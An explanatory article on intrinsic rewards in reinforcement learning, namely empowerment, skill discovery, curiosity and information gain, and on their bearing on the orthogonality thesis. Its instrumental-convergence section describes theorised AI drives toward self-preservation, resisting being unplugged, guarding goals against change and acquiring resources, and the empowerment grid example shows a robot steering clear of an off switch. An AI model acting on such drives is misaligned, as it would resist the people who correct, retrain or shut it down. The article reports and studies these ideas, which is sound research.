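# Empowerment, curiosity and novelty rewards: do they make agents more capable, and does that tie capability to goals?

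## Goals, rewards and the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Reinforcement learning trains a program or robot, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Usually the reward measures success at a task, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also tried rewarding agents for keeping their options open, visiting unfamiliar places or learning how their surroundings work, regardless of the task.

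Options and knowledge help with nearly any goal, so an agent with a quite different aim would also have reason to seek them as a means. Does an agent become more capable if it values them for their own sake? If so, would capable agents tend to have goals of that kind? A yes to both questions would be in tension with the orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The degree of tension depends on the version of the thesis.

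### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is standing in a corridor. A coin worth a reward of 1 is one step to its left. A key, worth nothing in itself, is one step to its right, and a locked cupboard containing a prize worth 5 is one step beyond the key. The robot picks up whatever it reaches, and the episode ends when it has the coin or gets to the cupboard.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: here, where the robot stands and whether it holds the key. An *action* is a choice open to the robot in that state, a step left or a step right. A *policy* is the rule that gives, for each state, the action the agent takes (or the probability of each action). Every action brings a *reward*, a single number, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor $\gamma$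 between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left has a return of 1. Going right gives 0 for the key and then $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ for the prize, so right is better. With $\gamma = 0.1$, which discounts later rewards much more heavily, the prize would add only 0.5, so the robot would take the coin. A state's *value* is the expected return from that state under a given policy. If the robot's policy is to go on to the cupboard, the key's square has a value of 5, even though reaching it gave no reward.

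The prize is this robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. The key is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because the key helps it get something else. Behaviour alone may not show which kind of goal the key is. A second robot that earns 2 for the key itself, as well as 5 for the prize, would also go right. If the cupboard is empty and both robots know it, the original robot takes the coin, since going right would earn it nothing. The second robot still goes right, because it earns 2 for the key and only 1 for the coin.

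So far the payment for keys looks like a plain distortion. It has a use, though, for a robot that does not yet know its corridor. Such a robot may find the coin early, never connect the key with the prize, and settle for a return of 1. Paying it for the key would bring it to within a step of the cupboard. A robot that already knew the layout and could plan two steps ahead would gain nothing. Much of the disagreement about capability comes down to how far real agents resemble the ignorant robot. (Capability means how well an agent achieves goals across many tasks, and researchers measure it in quite different ways.)

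### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An *extrinsic reward* is a reward for success at a task set from outside the agent. The coin and the prize are extrinsic rewards. Strictly speaking, the reward for keys is too, because a designer has to know in advance that keys matter. An *intrinsic reward* is based on the agent's own predictions, visits or influence, whatever the task. For example, a bonus for entering squares that the robot has seldom visited would be intrinsic. It would also lead the robot to the key without the designer needing to know what the key was for.

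*Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (2018) describes a typical arrangement. One neural network generates an intrinsic reward $r^i_t$ at each time step $t$. Another network, the policy, learns to maximise the sum $r_t = r^i_t + r^e_t$, where $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward. The extrinsic reward is zero most of the time, if not always, so for long stretches the agent has only the intrinsic reward to learn from.

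Adding an intrinsic reward runs against standard advice in the field, which is to reward a chess program only for winning. A program that earns points for captures may find a way to take pieces but lose the game. Designers who use intrinsic rewards accept a similar risk so that the agent has some signal to learn from when the task provides none. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) presents empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence over what it will later observe, as a "stepping stone towards more complex behaviour".

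The word "intrinsic" can be misleading here. Philosophers often use "intrinsic value" for what someone values for its own sake, which is a fact about the agent, whereas intrinsic reward is a feature of the training signal. A designer can add an intrinsic reward as a temporary aid and remove it later. Whether the trained agent comes to pursue for its own sake whatever earned it reward during training is a separate, empirical question.

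### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards are quantities from information theory, and two definitions cover most of what they need. The *entropy* of a variable $X$ measures how uncertain its outcome is before anyone observes it. Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), also describes it as the average surprise at seeing the outcome:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

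Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten equally likely outcomes, which have an entropy of about 3.32 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of $X$ minus the entropy that remains once $Y$ is known:

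$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Suppose an agent sets a switch to on or off with equal probability, and the switch controls a lamp. An observer who hasn't seen the switch has one bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Seeing the switch removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the switch and the lamp is one bit. If a loose wire makes the lamp do the opposite of the switch one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after seeing the switch, and the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If the wire is cut and the lamp flickers at random, the mutual information is zero. The lamp still has one bit of entropy, so its unpredictability is not evidence that the agent controls it.

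Mutual information is symmetric, so the lamp carries as much information about the switch as the switch does about the lamp. It measures influence when the two variables are an agent's actions and its later observations, and learning when they are an observation and some unknown fact about how the world works.

### The orthogonality thesis, weak and strong

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligent machine, for example, might care only about counting the grains of sand on one particular beach. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point represents a logically possible agent.

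Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality, and he illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all Bostrom's thesis requires. An argument that a fully rational being would love knowledge or goodness therefore doesn't count against the thesis unless lacking that love would also make the being worse at planning.

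The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. This second case deserves more attention than it gets, because the final goal affects the agent's capability. An agent that valued learning for its own sake might be the opposite case, with a goal that increases its capability.

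Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goal may still be hard to build. Elsewhere in the paper he says a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That may well be right, but it does not follow from orthogonality and needs a separate argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that an agent can exist with any tractable goal. Making paperclips is a tractable goal, so some possible agent optimises for paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need be no harder to build than its goal is to pursue, and that it need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything.

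Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and they would still eat and do useful research along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people who do it for the money. The claim excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It also requires only one suitable design for each goal, not that every architecture suit every goal.

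Evidence about curiosity could undermine the strong form of the claim, but not the weak form. Yudkowsky intends the strong form to hold in practice, and he grants that it would be false if a paperclip agent needed a mental defect that limited its intelligence to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. Lacking an appetite for knowledge could be a similar handicap. If agents without this appetite always ended up less capable than agents with it, given the same effort and computing power, then wanting only paperclips would limit an agent's capability in a way that the difficulty of making paperclips does not explain. Yudkowsky answers that a good enough planner would do the research anyway.

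*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also uses the labels "strong" and "weak", but for a distinction about the agent's environment, whereas Yudkowsky's is about how difficult the agent is to build. In the paper, the strong thesis is that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in any given environment. The weak thesis is that for nearly every pairing, there is some environment that allows it.

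### Instrumental convergence and the list of drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that much can be predicted about what intelligent agents will do, even if their final goals can vary this freely. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would tend to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, act like rational economic agents, guard their goals against change, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

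Omohundro's standard example, given in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play with its power off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire some, and its goal includes no concern for who owns it. The robot has these reasons even if nobody programmed it to fear death or want property. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that his nine-year-old nephew follows this reasoning easily, while members of his audiences have stood up red in the face to dispute it.

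Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is more guarded. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. People feel no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of almost anything else they want. "Convergent drive" is therefore best read as an instrumental goal that is useful for a wide range of final goals. The table lists Bostrom's five categories of these goals and the conditions under which the reason for pursuing each one weakens or disappears.

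| Convergent drive | Why it helps with most final goals | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals) | A future self with other goals would stop serving the present ones | Adopting a new goal, such as keeping promises, may win the trust of others |
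| Cognitive enhancement, including knowledge | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | Learning costs more than it brings, or reliable advice is available |
| Technological perfection | Better tools yield more from the same inputs | Developing or learning to use the tools costs too much |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project | The agent cannot make use of more, or rivals already hold what there is |

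Knowledge is the entry on Bostrom's list closest to curiosity rewards, and he qualifies it heavily. An agent that wants information only as a means gains nothing from information that will never affect its decisions. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

Bostrom also notes that one agent can value something as a means while another values it as an end. Humans often seem to value their own survival both for itself and for what it allows them to do, but a designer could build an artificial agent that does not value survival for its own sake. Scientific curiosity comes first in Bostrom's list of human values that a superintelligence might lack. A superintelligence without it would investigate the world only as far as its other goals required.

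Researchers still dispute how much the convergence thesis predicts. Theorems on power-seeking have formalized part of it, and in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to examine the claim that power is a convergent goal. He finds "an element of truth" in it. But an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give without substantive information about its final goals, so the claim may predict less than it seems to. He concludes that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

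*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to orthogonality on biological grounds. It calls scenarios about paperclip-making superintelligences highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation of intelligence from values. In evolved creatures, it argues, the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, and Bostrom would accept much of it. He expects even intelligent aliens, if they evolved, to have motives related to food, injury and offspring. He denies only that an artificial mind must share those motives.

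The claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence is about which agents are possible, so it requires only one possible design for each combination. Even if every combination is possible, goals and capability could be correlated among the agents that exist, because how common each combination is depends on how people build agents and how evolution selects them.

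## Empowerment: rewarding an agent for the options it has

Designers of adaptive systems usually have to write a new utility function for each task, and people who evolve agents in simulation have to do the same with fitness functions. The proposal to reward an agent for its options grew out of dissatisfaction with this. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv asked whether a single function could serve any organism, whatever it later needed. It would have to be local, meaning that an animal could use it without long experience or knowledge of distant places. It would also have to apply to every species while adjusting to each one's body and habitat.

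Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, lists some candidates that are too specific: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. All of them open up possibilities. More sugar gives the bacterium more time to move about and reproduce, higher rank gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money can buy many different things. Othello players had found something similar when they started to count "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

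Counting moves is too crude for a general measure, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory.

### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

They treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel, something like a telephone line. The agent sends a signal by acting, and receives whatever its sensors register some steps later. The *n-step empowerment* of a state $s$ is the most information that can get through:

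$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions beginning at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last action, and $I$ is the mutual information between the two for an agent that starts in $s$. The environment fixes how likely each reading is after each sequence. The agent can choose $p(a^n)$, the probability of picking each sequence, and the maximum is over all such choices. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity.

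Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does. In the switch and lamp example, if the agent always leaves the switch on, the mutual information between its actions and the lamp is zero, but its empowerment is still one bit because it could set the switch either way. Empowerment is therefore a property of a state, an environment and a set of actions, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody can literally optimise it by changing the policy. An agent that "maximises empowerment" usually moves to states where the capacity is high.

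### A grid with a corner and an off switch

Klyubin and colleagues' simplest example is a robot on a square grid. At each step it can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put, and its sensor detects which cell it is in. Over $n = 2$ steps it has $5 \times 5 = 25$ action sequences. In the open these lead to 13 different cells ($2n^2 + 2n + 1$ in general). The moves are reliable, so the robot can reach any of the 13 cells with certainty, and its empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits.

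If the robot chose all 25 sequences equally often, it would transmit about 3.54 bits, less than the full 3.70. This is because five sequences end where they began (staying put twice, or stepping out and back in any of four directions), while only one leads to the cell two steps to the left. To reach 3.70 bits, the robot has to favour sequences leading to cells that few sequences reach, so that it ends up in every reachable cell equally often.

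Walls reduce the number of outcomes, and so does an off switch. Suppose one cell of the grid is a plate that shuts the robot down if the robot steps on it. Once the robot is off, every sequence of actions has the same result.

| Where the robot is | Different outcomes after two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.70 |
| Diagonally in from a corner | 11 | 3.46 |
| Against a wall, next to a corner | 8 | 3.00 |
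| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose the robot always steps to the cell with the highest empowerment. From the corner it moves along one of the walls, where it has 8 outcomes instead of 6. It then steps away from the wall to a cell with 11, and two more steps take it to cells with 12 and then 13. If it is beside the plate, it will step anywhere but onto the plate, even into a corner. Its reward contains no term for corners or for survival. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death in the same way, because once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment is zero.

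The robot needs to know what the plate does, because it calculates its options using a model of what follows from each action. When it is next to the plate, it has 12 possible outcomes, because the plate blocks the only two-step route to the cell behind it. One of the 12 is being switched off, which counts as an option like any other as long as the robot can still choose.

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid and used a horizon of five steps. In an empty grid the robot can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box blocks some routes and slightly lowers the values around it, to a minimum of 5.86 bits. A box that the robot can push raises them to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot can then bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. The pushable box makes no difference if the sensor detects only the robot's own position.

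### Exact and approximate computation

The standard exact method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then measures how far the readings after each sequence differ from the average mix of readings, raises the probability of sequences with distinctive results, lowers the rest, and repeats until the mutual information stops rising. For the robot in the open, one round is enough. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that when every action has a fully predictable result, the algorithm weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same place. So staying put twice gets a fifth of the weight of moving left twice.

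The problem is the number of action sequences. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps. A robot arm with seven joints and three settings for each has 2,187 actions, which give about $5 \times 10^{16}$ sequences of five steps. The algorithm must also go through the possible states, and an agent that sees a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{400}$ of them.

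Mohamed and Rezende replaced the enumeration with an estimate that a neural network can learn. The hard part of the mutual information is the uncertainty about the action sequence that remains once the outcome is known. Calculating it requires the true probability of each sequence given its start and end, which is unknown. They substituted a network's guess, $q$, and obtained a lower bound:

$$I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A^n \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(A^n \mid S_{t+n}, s)\right]$$

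The network, called the decoder, receives the agent's first and last states and guesses the actions in between. Bad guesses make the right-hand side smaller, never larger, and perfect knowledge of the probabilities makes the two sides equal. Training alternates between improving the decoder and adjusting the action probabilities towards sequences it can identify. The method needs samples of experience and no table of transition probabilities. (The final empowerment figure comes from one more fitted network, so the guarantee covers the bound and not every number the system puts out.)

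Mohamed and Rezende computed empowerment both exactly and approximately for grid worlds with at most 400 states, using a five-step horizon. Both versions peaked in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors between two rooms. They then used the approximation in worlds too large for the exact method. In one, the agent could pick up a key that opened a door. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent had it, and close to the door afterwards. Rewarding the agent for keys had the same effect in the earlier corridor example, but here no designer had to know about keys. In another world, flowing lava reset the agent on contact, and the agent walled itself off in a corridor.

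### From action sequences to skills

An agent following a sequence of actions fixed in advance can't adjust to what happens along the way. Skill-discovery methods instead use *skills*, which are policies that each have a label $z$. A single network can hold many skills, behaving one way when the label is 3 and another when it is 7. During training, the agent draws a label at random and follows that skill, while a second network predicts the label from the agent's states. The reward depends on how accurate the prediction is.

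Two methods set the pattern. Variational Intrinsic Control, by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, identifies a skill from the state in which it ends. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), by Eysenbach and colleagues, does so at every step, with the reward

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing the label and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the second network gives to the right one. With four equally likely skills, a network that is 90 per cent sure of the right label yields about 1.85 bits, and one that can only guess yields nothing. Skills that lead to the same places are hard to tell apart, so training drives them towards different ones. DIAYN also rewards randomness within each skill. Researchers can then test whether the skills are any help when a task arrives.

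Skill-discovery rewards come from the same family as empowerment but have a different effect. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the capacity at a state *potential* empowerment, and the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from that state *effective* empowerment. It compares the agent to a hiker on a mountain, who at the summit has many trails to choose from and can either stay there or set off down one of them. Skill-discovery methods maximise effective empowerment, generally from a fixed starting state, so they train the hiker to walk down distinct trails but don't reward climbing the mountain first. In the paper's small grid world, an agent rewarded for potential empowerment fetched a key that opened up more of the grid, then went to the middle of the area it could now enter.

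The potential kind of empowerment has been difficult to estimate outside small grids, and until recently estimating it required an agent that could try things out. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first method that works from recordings alone. Earlier estimators check whether an agent ended up where its skill was meant to take it, which can't be done with recordings of unknown origin because nobody knows which skill the agent was using. Their method starts with 50 invented skills, learns where each would lead by chaining together single recorded steps, and adjusts the skills until their destinations are easy to tell apart.

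In a simulated game with a four-legged robot and a ball, the estimate rises as the robot approaches the ball and drops as soon as the robot kicks it away. In a maze with teleporters, the estimate falls sharply at each entrance because the agent cannot control where it will come out. Garg and colleagues adapted four older estimators to the same recordings, and all four did worse; one was at its maximum almost everywhere and another was virtually unbounded. True values are unavailable in these continuous worlds, so the evidence is that the maps look right to people who know the layouts. Mohamed and Rezende could check their estimates against exact values. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates effective empowerment for language-model agents.

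### Rewarding the variety of paths

Empowerment with a horizon of $n$ steps concerns only where the agent is after the last step. Two related proposals reward variety along the whole path.

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a physical system towards states with more diverse futures. For each state $x$, one considers every path the system might follow over a period $\tau$ and computes the entropy $S_c$ of the probabilities of those paths. The force points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest:

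$$F = T\, \nabla_x S_c(x, \tau)$$

with $T$ setting its strength. Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* describes the results: a particle in a box moved to the centre, a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and stayed inverted, and other models behaved in ways that resembled tool use and cooperation. Wissner-Gross and Freer took this as a first step towards a physical link between intelligence and entropy.

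Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the force ought to be zero in many of the systems it was meant to explain. If a system's next state depends only on its present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. When the random noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the path began. All states then have equal path entropy, so it doesn't rise in any direction and the force is zero. Kappen showed this for discrete time, and argued that the continuous version needs a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified. He also mentioned that walls might affect the entropy, which matters for the particle in its box and makes the result look less like a general law.

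Path entropy also differs from empowerment in counting chance events, so a lamp that flickers at random adds to path entropy but not to empowerment. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses causal entropy to describe how many futures are open to a person or community, but sets aside what it calls the controversial claim that intelligent systems tend to follow it.

The second proposal, the maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), puts the variety mainly in the agent's own choices. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extend it to worlds that the agent can only partly observe. Leaving that complication out, the value of a state is

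$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

The first entropy measures how much the agent varies its actions, and the second measures how varied their results are. The weight $\beta$ is zero in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulations. An agent with five actions and no dangers to avoid can then choose at random forever, earning $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ at each step, for a discounted total of about 16.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$. A dead agent has a single action, staying where it is, and earns nothing. As with empowerment, the agent avoids death because dying would remove its options.

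With $\beta = 0$, an agent has no reason to avoid a safe corner if bumping into a wall counts as an action, as it does in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid. The agent still has five actions to vary there, so the corner is worth as much as the safe centre of a room. Empowerment gives the corner a lower score because it treats actions with the same result as a single action.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the two principles on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent with none left died. The maximum-occupancy agent roamed between the two food sources while its energy was above about half of the maximum, and headed more directly for food when it was lower. The empowerment agent found one source and stayed near it. That is weak evidence against empowerment, because the two sources were eight steps apart and this agent looked only five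 steps ahead. Looking ten steps ahead would have been enough to include the other source, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that this would take too much computation. Maximum occupancy avoids this problem because the value of each state follows from the values of its neighbours, whereas empowerment requires a separate search over all $n$-step sequences for every state.

### Where empowerment breaks down

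Choosing the horizon is a problem even when empowerment is easy to compute. With $n = 2$, a robot in the open has the same 13 possible outcomes as it would in any nearby cell, so it has no reason to move, whatever is on the far side of the grid. A very long horizon can also remove any preference. On a five-by-five grid, a robot with eight steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has an empowerment of $\log_2 25$, or 4.64 bits. Only horizons in between produce a preference, and that preference depends on the horizon chosen. Ji and colleagues soften the cut-off by gradually reducing the weight of later states, but they still have to choose how quickly it falls. In two rooms joined by a door, a short horizon gave high values both at the door and in the middle of each room, while a longer one made only the door stand out.

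Garg and colleagues warn that adding empowerment to the reward can keep an agent in high-empowerment states, such as a well-connected spot, which is a problem if the aim is to explore. They propose crediting each action with the highest empowerment reached anywhere along its path, so the agent loses no reward by moving on.

Skill methods avoid the rapid growth in the number of action sequences, but the number of skills limits the mutual information they can reach. With 50 skills, it cannot exceed $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, which is less than the 5.93 bits of empowerment that Klyubin and colleagues' robot has over five steps in an empty grid.

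A deeper problem is that empowerment gives as much credit for control over things that don't matter as for control over things that do. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, using the example of an animal in a completely dark habitat that can produce a flash it can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the animal's eyes, whether or not the flash was useful. Similarly, an agent with time to set ten lamps, each with its own switch, can have up to 10 bits of empowerment, far more than the 3.70 bits the grid robot gets from being able to move around.

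Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous space, an agent may have any number of distinguishable skills that all end within an arbitrarily small region. Its empowerment then grows without limit. But if the reward changes smoothly from place to place, all the skills get almost the same reward, so having so many of them barely helps the agent.

The same paper gives the most precise answer so far to the question of 2005. Salge and colleagues had conjectured that empowerment helps with a wide range of goals. To test this mathematically, Ji and colleagues assume a finite list of states and draw a reward for each one independently from a bell curve centred on zero, equally wide for every state. The agent learns the rewards and picks whichever of its existing skills earns the most. On the scale of rewards they use, its average return is at least

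$$\frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between skills and future states. That is roughly half of $I$, measured with natural logarithms. So an agent that knows nothing about its future goals, in a world where every state is equally likely to matter, does get a guaranteed benefit from empowerment.

The guarantee is only a minimum, and a state with higher empowerment can still have a lower average return. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, an agent can reliably reach either of two places from one starting point, and can less reliably reach any of three places from another. Empowerment is higher at the first starting point, but the average return is higher at the second. If rewards are more likely in some states than in others, the guarantee no longer holds. An agent can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and earn almost no reward, because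 all its control may be over states that rarely carry one.

Food, injury and offspring matter more to an animal than most other features of its surroundings, and an engineer usually has some idea what a machine is for. In such cases, someone or something has to specify which options are worth having. Turner and colleagues' measure POWER starts with this information, in the form of a stated distribution of reward functions, and averages how well an agent could do over that distribution.

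## Information gain, prediction error and novelty: rewarding an agent for learning

Empowerment takes the agent's model of the world as given, so the grid robot gets no reward for finding out what the plate does. Other intrinsic rewards do reward the agent for learning such things. A few of these estimate how much the agent has learned. Most use something easier to compute, such as how badly the agent predicted what it saw or how rarely it has visited a place.

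### Two coins

Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent doesn't know about how its world works. The agent gives each possible $\theta$ a probability, and an observation $o$ changes those probabilities. The *information gain* from $o$ is the divergence between the beliefs after it and the beliefs before it:

$$IG(o) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid o)\, \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o)}{p(\theta)}$$

Information gain is zero if the observation doesn't change the agent's beliefs, and larger the more they shift. An agent choosing an action doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it has to use the average gain over possible observations. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) notes that this expected gain equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which is the mutual information between the next observation and $\theta$.

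Suppose an agent has two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent thinks these equally likely. It therefore predicts heads with probability 0.5 for both coins, and whichever way either one lands, the surprise is $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. The fair coin has taught it nothing. If the second coin lands heads, the probability that it favours heads goes up from 0.5 to 0.9, and the information gain is

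$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Tails would teach the agent just as much in the other direction.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, write the expected gain as the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part that comes from noise:

$$I(o;\theta) = H(o) - H(o \mid \theta)$$

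For the fair coin this is $1 - 1 = 0$. For the other it is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$, because someone who knew which way the coin was biased would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each flip. Researchers call uncertainty that more data can remove *epistemic*, and the noise that remains *aleatoric*. The table gives average values in bits as the agent keeps flipping each coin.

| Flip | Fair coin: surprise | Fair coin: information gain | Other coin: surprise | Other coin: information gain |
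|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| After very many | 1.00 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise would prefer the fair coin from the second flip onwards, even though it would learn nothing from flipping it. An agent rewarded for information gain would flip the other coin until it was nearly sure of that coin's bias, and then have no reason to flip either coin.

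Learning can also leave an agent less certain than before. If the second coin lands heads and then tails, the tails returns the agent to even odds and raises the entropy of its beliefs from 0.47 bits to 1. The divergence for that flip is still positive, about 0.74 bits, because the agent's beliefs changed a lot. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, defines the gain from a single observation as the drop in entropy, which would be negative here. The two definitions give the same value when averaged over what the agent might observe.

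### The noisy television

The earliest curiosity rewards encouraged agents to seek surprise. In an account of his own work, Schmidhuber (2010) describes a 1990 system whose intrinsic reward was proportional to the errors of its world model. This reward makes sense in a world without randomness, where every error comes from something the agent has yet to learn, but randomness causes errors that learning can't remove. The standard example is a television showing static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. An agent rewarded for prediction errors therefore has an incentive to keep watching it.

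In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. They added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the reward consistently. They built the maze because the effect had not appeared in their video-game experiments.

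Prediction errors can also persist without real randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that the cause can be a weak learning algorithm, a model too simple for the task or an environment the agent can only partly observe. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but predicting where each one will end up is so hard that the robot could go on playing with them and ignore everything else on the table.

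An agent rewarded for information gain should in principle avoid the television, because the reward subtracts the noise. How well this works depends on whether the agent can tell what is noise. An agent that never considers that the picture might be random may keep revising its beliefs as each supposed pattern fails. Nobody can calculate the exact gain for a large neural network, so every practical method uses an approximation, which can go wrong in its own ways.

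### Estimating what the agent has learned

Schmidhuber's first remedy was to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. If $e_n$ is the agent's prediction error before an observation and $e_{n+1}$ the error afterwards, its *learning progress* is $e_n - e_{n+1}$. On static, the error doesn't change, so the progress is zero. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, used four networks and a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm to steer an agent to where it expected the reliability of its predictions to rise fastest. By 1995 he was using the divergence between an agent's beliefs before and after an observation as the reward. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) restates the idea in terms of compression, with an agent earning reward when it finds a regularity that lets it describe its past observations more briefly. General relativity counts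 as this kind of progress because it compactly explained observations that departed from Newton's predictions.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how much the choice of reward can matter. It compares several rewards on a 30-by-30 grid in which half the cells show a new random pattern at every visit and the other half are predictable. The rewards include two that Schmidhuber published in 1991, labelled V1 and V2. After 35,000 steps with V1, the agent's average error on the predictable cells was 7.11, about as bad as the 7.07 that a perfect model would score on the random ones. With V2, it was 2.94. This is what one would expect if V1 rewards error and V2 rewards improvement.

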